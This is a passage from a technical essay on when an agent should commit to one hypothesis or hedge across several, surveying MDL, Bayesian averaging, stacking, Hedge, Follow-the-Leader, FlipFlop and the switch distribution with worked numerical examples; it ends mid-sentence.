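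Such rules usually come from experience, but experience can't fully justify them. Jesse Clifton and a coauthor, who work on AI safety, argue in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that a rule's past success is a reason to use it only if whatever made it work is still present. For example, trusting one's gut may work well for judging people but badly for picking shares. Past success also can't fully justify the belief that a new problem resembles the old ones without circular reasoning. Clifton and the coauthor conclude that the justification must eventually rest on principles that people accept for other reasons, such as Occam's razor.

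Some agents can use the bound εR to stop deliberating early, because it requires only rough estimates of how likely the leading hypothesis is to be wrong and how much the agent could lose if it is. If εR is well below the value of the resources that further thought would use, even with high estimates of both, the agent can commit without first working out the ideal amount of deliberation. The bound is least helpful when the agent has no idea how bad the worst outcome could be, since a low probability of error then isn't enough to justify committing.

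## What choosing one hypothesis costs in prediction

The bound εR limits what an agent can lose by committing once. An agent that makes a forecast every day can lose a little each time, and the total depends on how quickly it gives up wrong hypotheses. This loss is easiest to measure in forecasting, because the forecasts don't change what happens next.

Suppose that each hypothesis predicts one definite sequence of observations, and that the true one is in place m on a list ordered by prior weight. An agent that uses MDL follows the first hypothesis on the list that still fits the data. A wrong prediction refutes that hypothesis but perhaps no other, so the agent can make up to m − 1 mistakes. An agent that uses the whole mixture can take a weighted vote of the surviving hypotheses. It makes a mistake only when hypotheses with at least half of the surviving weight predict wrongly, and the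 mistake eliminates all of them. The true hypothesis always survives, so if its prior weight is w, the agent makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. If prior weights fall in proportion to 1/m² and the true hypothesis is in place 1,000, the limit is 999 mistakes for MDL and about 20 for the vote. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, uses this comparison between MDL and the mixture to explain the general case.

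### Two limits on the total error

Most hypotheses give probabilities instead of certainties. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the predicted and true probability of each possible next observation, summed over all observations and time steps. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the mixture's expected total error is at most ln(1/w), even if the agent predicts forever.

To prove this bound, let P(x) be the probability of the observations x under the true hypothesis, and M(x) their probability under the mixture. The mixture contains the term w P(x), where w is the true hypothesis's weight, so M(x) ≥ w P(x) and ln(P(x)/M(x)) is at most ln(1/w). This logarithm is a sum with one term for each observation. The expected value of each term is at least the squared error of the mixture's prediction for that observation, so the expected sum of the squared errors is at most ln(1/w).

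There are two main ways to predict with MDL. *Static* MDL selects the best hypothesis for the data so far and uses its forecast. *Dynamic* MDL takes each possible next observation in turn and finds the best hypothesis for the data with that observation added. Write S(x) for the highest value of w(h) P(x | h) over all hypotheses h. The dynamic method compares S(xa) for each possible next observation a, then scales these scores so that they sum to one. Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, proved in 2004 that the total expected squared error of this method is at most

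1/w + ln(1/w).

The logarithm appears for the same reason as before, since S(x) is also at least w P(x). The 1/w comes from scaling the scores to sum to 1. Different hypotheses may score best for different continuations, so the continuations' scores can add up to more than S(x). Dividing by this larger sum lowers the probability of the actual continuation. Over all possible histories, the excesses add up to at most 1. But the effect of each excess depends on its size relative to S(x), which may be as small as w P(x), so their total effect on the expected error can be as large as 1/w.

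Poland and Hutter show with an example that the limit is realistic. The example has 1,024 hypotheses with equal weights. Under one of them, every observation is a 1. Under each of the other 1,023, the observations switch permanently from 1 to 0 at a different step, from the first to the 1,023rd. The actual observations are always 1.

At each of the first 1,023 steps, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0. The mixture gives that outcome a probability of 1/1,024 at the first step, 1/1,023 at the second, and so on up to 1/2. Its squared errors add up to about 1.3. Dynamic MDL compares the best hypothesis that predicts a 0 with the best one that predicts a 1. Both have a weight of 1/1,024, so dynamic MDL gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, even when hundreds of hypotheses predict a 1. Its squared error is 0.5 at every step, or about 512 in total.

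The result for static MDL depends on how the agent breaks ties, because all the surviving hypotheses have equal weight:

| Method | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Mixture | 1.3 |
| Dynamic MDL | 511.5 |
| Static MDL, ties go to "always 1" | 0 |
| Static MDL, ties go to the latest switch | 2 |
| Static MDL, ties broken at random | 13 on average |
| Static MDL, ties go to the earliest switch | 2,046 |

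Slight differences in prior weight can do as much harm as an unlucky tie-break. If sequences that switch earlier have slightly higher weights, static MDL predicts an immediate switch 1,023 times in a row. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove that static MDL's total error is never more than 21/w, which is 21,504 in this example.

Dynamic MDL saves little computation in return for its errors. According to *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*, it takes almost as much computation as the full mixture. Static MDL is the version people use. Fitting a neural network with a complexity penalty, then predicting with that network alone, is roughly static MDL.

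Because of these limits, the choice of language also matters more for dynamic MDL than for the mixture. Under the 2^(−K) prior, the mixture's limit is about 0.69K, while the limit for dynamic MDL is slightly more than 2^K. If one language takes ten more bits than another to describe the true hypothesis, the mixture's limit rises by 6.9, but the limit for MDL becomes about a thousand times as high. A well-chosen prior can keep MDL's limit low. For example, if the very simple hypothesis "always 1" had a weight of one half, the limit for dynamic MDL would be only 2.7.

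### How bad this is in practice

The switching-sequence example is contrived, but the same loss of accuracy can occur with ordinary coins. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2004) considers a fair coin and a list of false hypotheses under which the chance of heads is 75 per cent, 62.5 per cent, 56.25 per cent and so on, each half as far from fair as the one before. With about a million hypotheses of equal weight, the total squared error of static MDL is at least 12,000, while the mixture's is at most about 14.

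The expected error on any one toss still falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tosses, so the huge total builds up only over an extremely long run. Poland and Hutter consider such slow accumulation tolerable. They worry more about cases like the switching sequences, where a large error persists from the start. MDL is therefore most dangerous when a process may change without warning, since a long record of 1s doesn't distinguish the hypotheses that predict a switch tomorrow from those that predict one next year.

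Poland and Hutter also turn the limit on forecasting error into a limit on bad decisions. Suppose that the agent makes a decision at each step, loses between 0 and 1 depending on the next observation, and can't influence the observations. Let L be the total expected loss of someone who knows the true hypothesis. An agent that decides by static MDL then has an expected loss of at most

L + 2√(42L/w) + 42/w.

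The extra loss per decision goes to zero as the number of decisions grows, whatever the stakes of each one. But with a weight of 1/1,024, the last term of the bound alone is about 43,000, so the bound is useless for an agent that will make only a few thousand decisions. Poland and Hutter concede that 1/w is often too large for the bounds to be directly useful in practice.

An agent that commits to the best current hypothesis can still learn. If the list is countable and contains the truth, the forecasts of the mixture and of both kinds of MDL converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Hutter proves a stronger result for MDL. Given the data so far, every event has a probability under the selected hypothesis and a true probability, including events that concern the whole infinite future, such as "inflation will never again exceed 5 per cent". The largest difference between these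 two probabilities over all events, called the *total variation distance*, goes to zero with probability one.

The proof relies on the fact that a false hypothesis can't keep giving the data a probability comparable to the true one unless its forecasts approach the true forecasts. If the probability it gives becomes negligible by comparison, MDL eventually stops selecting it. The result doesn't require the observations to be independent or the process to be stable over time.

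There is no general limit on how long this takes. If the only hypotheses are "always 1" and "n ones, then zeros", and the second is true, an agent that starts with the first can't discover its mistake for n steps, and n can be any number.

Hutter applies the result to an agent that follows a fixed policy. The value that MDL assigns to this policy converges to its true value. However, Hutter warns that adopting whichever policy looks best under the selected hypothesis is often a bad idea, because such a policy doesn't explore enough.

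### Whether the choice ever settles

An agent that uses MDL can get its forecasts right without ever settling on a hypothesis, but it does settle when the data are repeated tosses of one coin. Each toss favours the true bias over any other by a fixed number of bits on average, so the lead grows without limit and the agent eventually selects the true bias for good. Poland and Hutter prove that the agent also settles, though not necessarily on the truth, when the probabilities change from step to step. Their proof assumes that the observations are independent under every hypothesis, and that each hypothesis gives every observation either zero probability or at least some fixed minimum.

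If hypotheses' predictions can come arbitrarily close to certainty, the agent may switch between hypotheses forever. In one of Poland and Hutter's examples, two hypotheses both make a 1 more and more probable. After each successive 1, the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other is 0.667, 0.778, 0.726, 0.750, 0.738, 0.744 and so on, approaching about 0.742 from alternating sides. If the prior weights make 0.742 the break-even point, the selected hypothesis changes at every step. The switching doesn't harm the forecasts, because both hypotheses soon predict a 1 with near certainty.

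The agent may also settle on a false hypothesis. Suppose the observations are always 0, and the true hypothesis, which predicts this with certainty, has a prior weight of 1/8. The remaining weight is on a false hypothesis under which the probability of a 1 is 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. An endless run of 0s has a probability of about 0.29 under this hypothesis, so its score falls toward 7/8 × 0.29, or about 0.25, while the true hypothesis's score stays at 0.125. The false hypothesis therefore always has the higher score, but its forecasts soon become almost perfect.

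Settling on a hypothesis that forecasts well is less reassuring for an agent that has to choose between policies than for a forecaster, because two hypotheses that agree about everything the agent sees under its current policy may disagree about what would happen if it acted differently. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors rely on this kind of disagreement.

### If the agent may keep only one

Sometimes an agent has to choose a single hypothesis and use it for many forecasts, perhaps because a hospital wants one formula on a form. *Optimal Predictive Model Selection* (Barbieri and Berger, 2004) shows that the MAP hypothesis, though the obvious choice, is often the wrong one for linear models, which predict a quantity by adding up variables multiplied by coefficients.

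Under squared error, the best single model is the one whose forecasts are closest on average to the forecasts of the mixture. Suppose that the variables are uncorrelated and that each coefficient has the same estimate in every model that includes it. Let pᵢ be the total posterior weight of the models that include variable i, and let lᵢ be 1 if the chosen model includes it and 0 if not. The extra loss from using that model instead of the mixture is then

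Σᵢ bᵢ² qᵢ (lᵢ − pᵢ)²,

where bᵢ is the estimated coefficient and qᵢ is the average squared value of the variable. To make each term as small as possible, the agent should include a variable exactly when pᵢ is at least one half. Barbieri and Berger call the result the *median probability model*.

For example, a forecaster may be unsure whether to fit a constant, a straight line or a curve, with posterior weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The constant is the MAP model. The slope belongs to both of the other models, so its probability is 0.6, while that of the curvature is 0.3. The median probability model is therefore the straight line. If each term counts equally, so that bᵢ²qᵢ is 1, the extra loss is 0.25 for the straight line, 0.45 for the constant and 0.65 for the curve. The straight line has the smallest loss because it differs from either alternative by only one term. Blocking neither shaft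 is the best choice in the mine for a similar reason. The forecaster needs the weights of all three models to choose the straight line, even though the forecast then uses only that model.

Barbieri and Berger tested the rule on a curve that no model on the list could match exactly. In nine simulated settings, the median probability model had a lower average loss than the MAP model in eight and the same loss in the ninth. In one setting with 30 data points, the loss was 0.89 for the median probability model, 0.99 for the MAP model and 0.84 for the full mixture. Overall, the median probability model was about as good as the mixture, slightly better in three settings and slightly worse in three. It can also be easier to find, because with 30 variables the agent needs only 30 inclusion probabilities, whereas it would have to compare about a billion models to find the MAP model.

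The median probability model can leave out important information when variables are correlated. Suppose three thermometers give nearly identical readings, each model with a single thermometer has a weight of 0.3, and a model with none has a weight of 0.1. Each thermometer then has an inclusion probability of only 0.3, so the median probability model leaves out all three, although the probability that temperature matters is 0.9. My Favourite Theory had a similar problem when one hypothesis was split into several versions. The MAP model does better here because it includes one thermometer. Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018) nevertheless conclude in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* that correlation usually harms the median probability model only slightly, and less than it harms the MAP model. Their numerical evidence comes mainly from problems with two variables.

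### When no hypothesis on the list is true

The bounds on squared error assume that the list of hypotheses contains the true one. Hutter rejects as exaggerated the common claim that MDL, unlike Bayesian averaging, does not need this assumption. One can use MDL without it, but the results may be poor. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) makes the same point about both methods and cites work by Peter Grünwald and John Langford.

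The mixture keeps one guarantee even when every hypothesis on the list is false: M(x) ≥ w(h) P(x | h) for each hypothesis h. It therefore encodes the data in at most log₂(1/w(h)) more bits than h does. But Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2007) shows that a forecaster that compresses data well can still make bad decisions.

In a version of their example with round numbers, an agent sorts cases into two equally common types, using an endless list of yes-or-no clues. In 60 per cent of cases, every clue is right. In the other 40 per cent, the hard cases, the first clue is right three times in four and every other clue is a coin toss. Overall, the first clue is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and each of the others in 20 per cent. Each of the agent's hypotheses predicts the type from one clue, with the same error rate in every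 case. All of these hypotheses are false, because a clue's error rate depends on whether the case is hard.

After 1,000 cases, describing their types using the first clue takes about 469 bits, nearly all of them to state where the clue was wrong. About 400 of the cases were hard, so among the first 2^400 or so clues there is probably one that was right every time by luck. With an efficient code for positions on the list, naming this clue takes about 420 bits, and describing the types then takes no more. MDL therefore selects the lucky clue, which will be wrong in 20 per cent of new cases. More data don't help, because when a new case refutes one lucky clue, another further down the list takes its place, and the gap between the two description lengths keeps growing.

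Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because the mixture spreads its weight over a great many lucky clues that split about evenly on a new hard case. Its forecast for hard cases is therefore close to 50 per cent for each type, and an agent that acts on it is also wrong in about 20 per cent of all cases. The first clue would make half as many mistakes, but the evidence never shifts the weight back to it because the mixture's forecasts need fewer bits per case, about 0.40 against 0.47.

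Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found a similar failure in ordinary regression, without an endless list of clues (*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*, 2017). Their models assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, but the simulated data were noisier in some places than in others. As the data accumulated, the posterior moved towards worse models with more and more variables.

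The repair they propose is to give the evidence less influence, by making the posterior weight of h proportional to

w(h) × P(D | h)^η,

with η below 1. The agent chooses η by checking how well different values would have predicted the data as they arrived. In the example with the clues, an η of 0.8 would be low enough for MDL. It reduces the first clue's total from 469 bits to about 375, while no other clue can get below about 397. A lower η also makes the agent slower to abandon any hypothesis, so this remedy for misspecification involves more hedging.

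Even when Bayesian averaging works as intended, it hedges only temporarily. Thomas Minka made this point in his note *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (2000). The weights express uncertainty about which single hypothesis is true, so with enough data, nearly all the weight usually ends up on one of them. An agent wants this if one of the hypotheses is true, but it can be a mistake if none is.

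Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and the agent's only hypotheses are 50 per cent and 90 per cent, with equal prior weights. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the 50 per cent hypothesis is about 1,260 times as probable as the other, so the mixture predicts heads with a probability of almost exactly 50 per cent. A fixed, equally weighted average of the two hypotheses would have correctly predicted 70 per cent. Minka's solution adds such combinations to the list of hypotheses, so that the posterior can concentrate on one of them.

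*Stacking* gets a similar result without a longer list. Yuling Yao, Aki Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, choose the weights a(h) that maximise

Σᵢ log Σₕ a(h) P(yᵢ | the other data, h).

The inner sum is the combined forecast for observation yᵢ when each hypothesis has been fitted to all the data except yᵢ. Leaving out yᵢ prevents a flexible hypothesis from gaining weight just because it was fitted to that observation. In the coin example there is nothing to fit, and the best weights are one half each, which gives the correct forecast of 70 per cent. Stacking chooses the combination that would have forecast best, whereas Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by how probable it is to be true. Yao and colleagues recommend stacking when the true hypothesis is not on the list.

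Stacking is a better hedge for an agent that has to forecast more data of the same kind, but its weights are not probabilities. Equal weights on the two coins don't mean that each has a 50% chance of being the true one, since both are certainly false. An agent can't simply put these weights into the sum for V(w, π) when its decision depends on which hypothesis is true. Stacking also requires a record of many similar cases, and the rescuers have only one mine.

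## What it costs to keep hedging after the evidence has arrived

If one forecaster has done better than nine others for thousands of days, an agent that keeps hedging by giving the nine some weight will make worse decisions than one that has dropped them. The theory of *prediction with expert advice* measures this loss without assuming that any hypothesis is true, or even that the data are random.

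In each round, each of K experts proposes something, such as a forecast or an investment. (K is the number of experts here, not Kolmogorov complexity.) The agent divides its weight among the experts and then observes each one's loss, a number between 0 and 1. Its own loss is the weighted average of theirs. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert. The experts can be the best policies for different hypotheses, as long as the agent learns how each policy would have done, including those it did not follow. An investor can learn this from share prices.

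### One scale from averaging to commitment

The standard method, *Hedge*, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1997, gives expert k a weight proportional to

exp(−η L(k)),

where L(k) is the expert's total loss so far and η is the *learning rate*. If two experts have total losses of 10 and 12, the better one gets a weight of 0.55 when η is 0.1, 0.88 when η is 1, and practically all the weight when η is 10.

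De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) point out in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* that Bayesian updating and commitment are both special cases of this rule. If an expert's loss is the *log loss*, minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, then exp(−L(k)) is the probability that expert k gave to the whole record. With η = 1, the weights are then the posterior weights from equal priors. As η grows without limit, all the weight moves to the expert with the smallest total loss. This is *Follow-the-Leader*, which under log loss selects the MAP hypothesis. An η below 1 gives the cautious posterior that Grünwald and van Ommen proposed for misspecified models.

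To see what a given η costs, define the *mix loss* of a round as

m = −(1/η) ln Σₖ w(k) exp(−η ℓ(k)),

where w(k) is the expert's current weight and ℓ(k) its loss in that round. Each round's sum is the ratio between the new total of the unscaled weights and the old one, so over T rounds the intermediate totals cancel. The mix losses add up to −(1/η) ln[(1/K) Σₖ exp(−η L(k))]. The sum in the brackets contains the best expert's term, so the total mix loss exceeds the best expert's loss by at most (ln K)/η. By another inequality of Hoeffding's, the agent's actual loss exceeds the mix loss by at most η/8 in any round. Therefore

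regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is large if the agent is slow to leave bad experts, and the second if it overreacts to single rounds. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the same trade-off as one between slow learning and sensitivity to adversarial noise. The two terms are equal, and their sum is smallest, when η = √(8 ln K / T), which gives

regret ≤ √(T ln K / 2).

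With ten experts and a million rounds, η is about 0.0043 and the bound is about 1,070, or roughly one unit of loss per thousand rounds. The bound holds for every sequence of losses, and no method has a substantially better guarantee of that kind.

If an agent starts with unequal weights, the bound in *Optimizing the Preconditioner* (2026) replaces ln K with ln(1/w) for an expert with starting weight w. If the weight is 2^(−l) for a codeword of l bits, the first term becomes 0.69 l/η, so the bound on the agent's loss relative to an expert is lower when the expert's codeword is shorter.

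For forecasts under log loss, the regret bound does not grow. When the agent announces the mixture's forecast and η is 1, its loss equals the mix loss, so its regret is at most the mixture's usual ln(1/w), or 2.3 for ten equally weighted experts. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives the general condition for this, *mixability*, which requires a combined forecast to do sufficiently better than the experts' average loss. The bound grows when combining the experts' proposals brings no such gain, as when an investor splits money between two funds and earns the average of their returns.

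An agent that cannot split its action can instead draw one expert at random in each round, with probabilities equal to the weights. According to *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025), over T rounds this adds at most √(T ln(1/δ) / 2) to the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million rounds and a δ of 5 per cent, this is about 1,220, so the randomness of the draws can matter as much as the hedging.

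### Following the leader

Follow-the-Leader does well when one expert is steadily better. De Rooij and colleagues prove that its regret is at most the number of rounds in which a current leader loses its place. If the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and one expert has the lowest average loss, a leader loses its place only finitely many times.

A simple case is guessing the next bit in a random sequence that is 70 per cent 1s. *The SMART Approach to Instance-Optimal Online Learning* (Banerjee, Bhatt and Yu, 2024) shows that the regret of guessing the majority so far is half the number of times the counts of 0s and 1s have been equal, including at the start. Here that averages 1.25, however long the sequence runs. The method with the best worst-case guarantee, which Thomas Cover found in 1966, has a regret of about 400 after a million bits, whatever the bits are.

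But on some sequences Follow-the-Leader fails in almost every round. With two experts, A and B, the worst case looks like this:

| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Leader before the round | Loss of Follow-the-Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | tie | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |

The pattern continues, and the leader always loses. After 1,000 rounds, Follow-the-Leader has lost 999.25 and expert A has lost 499.5, so the regret is about 500, or T/2.

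A small change at the beginning reverses the result. Suppose that A loses 1 in each of the first two rounds, and that the experts then take turns to lose, starting with B. Expert B stays one or two units ahead, so Follow-the-Leader never changes its mind and has a regret of 0.5. The regrets after 1,000 rounds of each sequence are:

| Method | Leader always loses | B stays ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-Leader | 500 | 0.5 |
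| Hedge, η = 1 | 123 | 75 |
| Hedge, η = 0.0745 (tuned) | 9.5 | 10.2 |

The tuned rate protects well against the first sequence, but in the second it loses about 20 times as much as commitment does. A moderate rate η does badly on both sequences, so it doesn't give an agent the advantages of both methods.

### When to stop committing

Running Hedge with the two methods as the experts doesn't work either, because choosing between them adds regret of order √T, which can be far more than the regret of the better method.

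De Rooij and colleagues propose *FlipFlop*, which alternates between the two. Its cautious half is *AdaHedge*, a version of Hedge that sets its own learning rate, η. In every round, AdaHedge measures the gap between its actual loss and the mix loss, then sets η to ln K divided by the sum of the gaps so far. On easy data the gaps stay small, so η stays high.

Follow-the-Leader's regret is exactly the sum of these gaps, so the sum measures the extra loss from commitment so far. FlipFlop keeps one sum for the rounds in which it followed the leader and another for the rounds in which it used AdaHedge. It starts by following the leader, switches to AdaHedge when the first sum exceeds about 1.9 times the second, and switches back when the second exceeds about 1.24 times the first. It follows the leader only for short periods on the sequence where the leader always loses, but soon returns to Follow-the-Leader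 for good on the sequence where B stays ahead.

FlipFlop's regret is at most 5.64 times that of Follow-the-Leader, plus 4.64. If Follow-the-Leader would have had a regret of 10, FlipFlop's is at most about 61. FlipFlop's regret is also within a constant factor of AdaHedge's worst-case guarantee, apart from smaller terms. For ten experts and a million rounds, FlipFlop's worst-case guarantee is about 4,400, four times the bound for tuned Hedge.

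Banerjee and colleagues get a smaller factor with a simpler rule that switches at most once. They compare the problem to deciding whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how long the season will last. A skier who rents until the total rent equals the purchase price, and then buys, never spends more than about twice the least possible. Their method, SMART, likewise uses Follow-the-Leader until its regret to date reaches the worst-case regret of a safe method, then switches to the safe method and ignores all earlier losses. This works because Follow-the-Leader's regret to date never falls and the agent can always calculate it.

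SMART's regret is at most one more than twice the smaller of Follow-the-Leader's regret and the safe method's guarantee. Choosing the switching point at random within a certain range lowers the factor to 1.58 on average. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that no method can get the factor below 1.43 on every sequence, so an agent that doesn't know in advance whether to commit can't always match the better option. With a million rounds and ten experts, an agent using the deterministic rule would commit until its regret reached about 1,070, then switch to the safe method, and its total regret would be at most about 2,150. Unlike FlipFlop, this rule needs the number of rounds in advance.

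### Letting the rate fall

An agent can avoid much of the loss from hedging without ever committing to one hypothesis. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2019) compares two ways of setting the rate in ordinary Hedge. One uses a constant rate tuned to the total number of rounds, as above. The other starts with a high rate and lowers it each round, with ηₜ = 2√(ln K / t) in round t.

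In the paper's easiest example, one of ten experts never loses and the other nine lose 1 in every round. If Hedge uses a constant rate tuned for a million rounds, the perfect expert's weight takes 512 rounds to reach one half, and the agent's total loss is about 537. With the falling rate, Hedge loses about 1.8. Follow-the-Leader loses 0.9, all of it in the first round, before it has any evidence.

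This advantage extends to noisy data. Suppose that the losses in different rounds are independent draws from one distribution, and that the best expert's average loss is lower than anyone else's by at least Δ. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that the agent with the falling rate then has an expected regret, relative to that expert, of at most

(4 ln K + 25) / Δ.

This limit does not depend on the number of rounds. With ten experts and a lead of 0.1, the bounds are:

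| Rounds | Constant rate, any data | Falling rate, any data | Falling rate, lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 107 | 152 | 342 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,073 | 1,517 | 342 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,730 | 15,174 | 342 |

The bound in the last column is higher than the bound for any data in short runs, but much lower in long ones. These are upper bounds, so a constant rate might do better than its bound on easy data. But Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that a constant rate's regret grows in proportion to √(T ln K) even with the perfect expert.

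The proof for the falling rate divides time into two phases. In the first, chance can obscure which expert is best. This phase lasts a number of rounds proportional to (ln K)/Δ², about 1,840 in the proof's version of the example, and the bound that holds for any data limits its regret to about 65. In the second, the best expert is very probably ahead by at least Δt/2 after t rounds, and the combined weight of the others falls so quickly that the regret they add has a finite total. This happens even though the agent never gives any expert a weight of exactly zero, so the lasting regret under the constant rate comes from weights that move too slowly, not from hedging as such.

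Committing to one expert couldn't avoid the regret from the early phase. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that every method has regret at least proportional to (ln K)/Δ on some data with a lead of Δ. In their simulation with ten experts and a lead of 0.1, the falling rate did nearly as well as Follow-the-Leader, while the constant rate did clearly worse.

The falling rate can still be too slow when the differences between experts are small but consistent. If the perfect expert's nine rivals lose 0.001 in every round instead of 1, one round is enough to identify the perfect expert. But Hedge with the falling rate loses about 535 over a million rounds, because it treats such small differences as possible noise. AdaHedge loses less than 0.01. Multiplying all the losses by a constant doesn't change its weights, so it learns from the data what counts as a large difference.

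*From Many Models, One* (2025) applies constant, falling and AdaHedge rates to combining macroeconomic forecasts, and suggests that the factor of 2 in the falling rate may be too conservative when nobody is choosing the losses to harm the agent. *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) adapts the rate in repeated games and guarantees a regret of at most 9√(T ln K) against any losses, nearly 13 times the bound for tuned Hedge. All these bounds also assume that no single loss exceeds a known or moderate size, so they don't cover hypotheses that matter because of one extreme loss. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) finds that when losses are heavy-tailed and their scale is unknown, the regret bounds of earlier methods include an extra term of order √(KT), which grows much faster with the number of experts than √(T ln K) does.

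Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, also want the agent to do almost as well as a trusted baseline, such as the standard treatment for a disease. Their method, COMPASS-Hedge, starts close to the baseline and moves away as evidence against it accumulates. Its regret relative to the baseline grows only like (ln T)². It also keeps versions of both guarantees that Mourtada and Gaïffas proved, but these too contain a factor of (ln T)², which is about 190 for a million rounds. With ten experts and a lead of 0.1, the bound for easy data would be about 4,400 even if all its unstated constants were 1, so tuned Hedge still has the better guarantee at that length.

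### When the average catches up too late

In the cases so far, the same expert has been best throughout. If a different one becomes best, an agent that ranks experts by their whole record can be slow to notice, whether it hedges or commits.

This often happens with forecasting models that are still learning. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2018), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, used two models to predict Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. The simpler model predicts each character from the one before it, and the complex model from the two before it. Both learn the probabilities as they go. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the simpler model would have 2,450 free probabilities and the complex one 122,500, so the complex model predicts poorly at first.

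After about 100,000 characters, the simpler model's total log loss was about 40,000 bits lower than the complex model's. The complex model predicted better from then on, but it didn't catch up until about character 310,000. Until then, the Bayesian average behaved like the simpler model, because the posterior odds had reached about 2^40,000 to 1 in its favor. Switching to the complex model at character 100,000 would have saved about 40,000 bits, or 0.19 bits per character over the next 210,000. Van Erven and colleagues call this the *catch-up phenomenon*.

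With equal priors, the average still stayed within one bit of the better model, as guaranteed. But that guarantee is only relative to using a single model from start to finish, and here switching models partway through does much better than either model alone.

Changing the learning rate η would not fix this. With equal starting weights, the complex model has less than half the weight until its total loss is as low as the simpler model's, whatever η is. Follow-the-Leader would also have stayed with the simpler model until character 310,000. A tiny η would keep the two weights nearly equal, so the worse model would still get about half the weight at every stage.

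### Hypotheses about when to switch

Van Erven and colleagues fix this with the *switch distribution*, in which each hypothesis is a plan such as "use the simpler model for the first 100,000 characters and the complex one after that". The agent puts a prior on the number of models used in succession, the times of the switches, and the model used in each period, then averages over the plans by Bayes' rule.

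Allowing for one switch adds very little log loss. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 1/4 to exactly one switch, 1/2 to each choice of model, and 1/(t(t + 1)) to a switch at time t. The plan above then has a prior weight of about 2^(−37), so the switch distribution's total log loss is at most 37 bits more than the plan's. Switching reduces the loss by about 40,000 bits. If no switch is worthwhile and the prior gives a probability of 1/2 to plans without one, the switch distribution's log loss is at most one bit more than the ordinary average's.

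The agent can track the plans without listing them by storing two weights for each model, one for plans that may still switch and one for plans that have made their last switch. After each observation it updates both by Bayes' rule, then redistributes a small share of the first kind of weight among the models. The computation grows in proportion to the number of models times the number of observations. Because some plans never switch again, the agent can still settle on a single model. Under fairly general conditions, if one of the models is true, its weight goes to 1.

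*Fixed share*, an older method by Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth, redistributes weight in a similar way, but for a world that changes. According to *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, its regret relative to the best sequence of experts with m switches is of order √(Tm ln(KT)) for bounded losses and m ln(KT) for mixable ones. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) uses a version whose experts are models of different complexity that read information out of a neural network. One switch between two of these models within 310,000 observations would add about 20 bits to the code length. *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (2017) describes a form of the catch-up phenomenon in large networks and remedies it by switching between the predictions of individual neurons. *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) uses the switch distribution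 to weight several output layers, because ordinary posterior weights react too slowly.

A committed Bayesian can object that the models or the priors must have been wrong. For any two distributions P and Q over the data, the expected value of Q/P under P is at most 1, so the probability under P that Q beats P by k bits or more is at most 2^(−k). Under the ordinary average, what happened with *Dorian Gray* therefore had a probability of at most 2^(−40,000). Some Bayesians told van Erven and colleagues that the remedy was to find better models or priors.

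Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models are preferable, but reply that people work with wrong models all the time and may have no practical way to find the right prior. They also point out that the switch distribution is itself a kind of prior. Neither of the two models generated Wilde's novel, so this is another case of misspecification. The posterior was a sensible measure of which model had described the whole text better so far, but the forecaster needed to know which would predict the next character better.

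Once the agent asks the second question, hedging hardly matters in this example. Van Erven and colleagues also tried using only the model that the switch distribution made most probable at each step. This did only a few bits worse than averaging the models with the same probabilities, and it beat the ordinary Bayesian average by about 40,000 bits. They found the same pattern in their simulations, but they have no proof that committing to the most probable model always works so well.

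## When an improbable hypothesis governs the policy: US inflation in the 1970s

When one hypothesis has nearly all the weight, its forecasts are almost the same as the mixture's. The best policies under the two can still be very different, because expected utility multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the policy's utility under that hypothesis. A large enough loss under a very improbable hypothesis can therefore determine which policy is best.

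### How a small weight can decide

Suppose a town can reinforce its dam for 1 million dollars. Its engineers give a weight of 0.98 to the hypothesis that the dam is sound and 0.02 to the hypothesis that it will burst and cause 200 million dollars of damage unless the town reinforces it. Reinforcing costs 1 million dollars and doing nothing costs 4 million on average, so the town should reinforce the dam even though it is very probably sound.

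In general, let ε be the weight of the improbable hypothesis. Let g be the cost of caution if the favoured hypothesis is true, and D the amount that caution saves if the improbable one is true. Caution is better when

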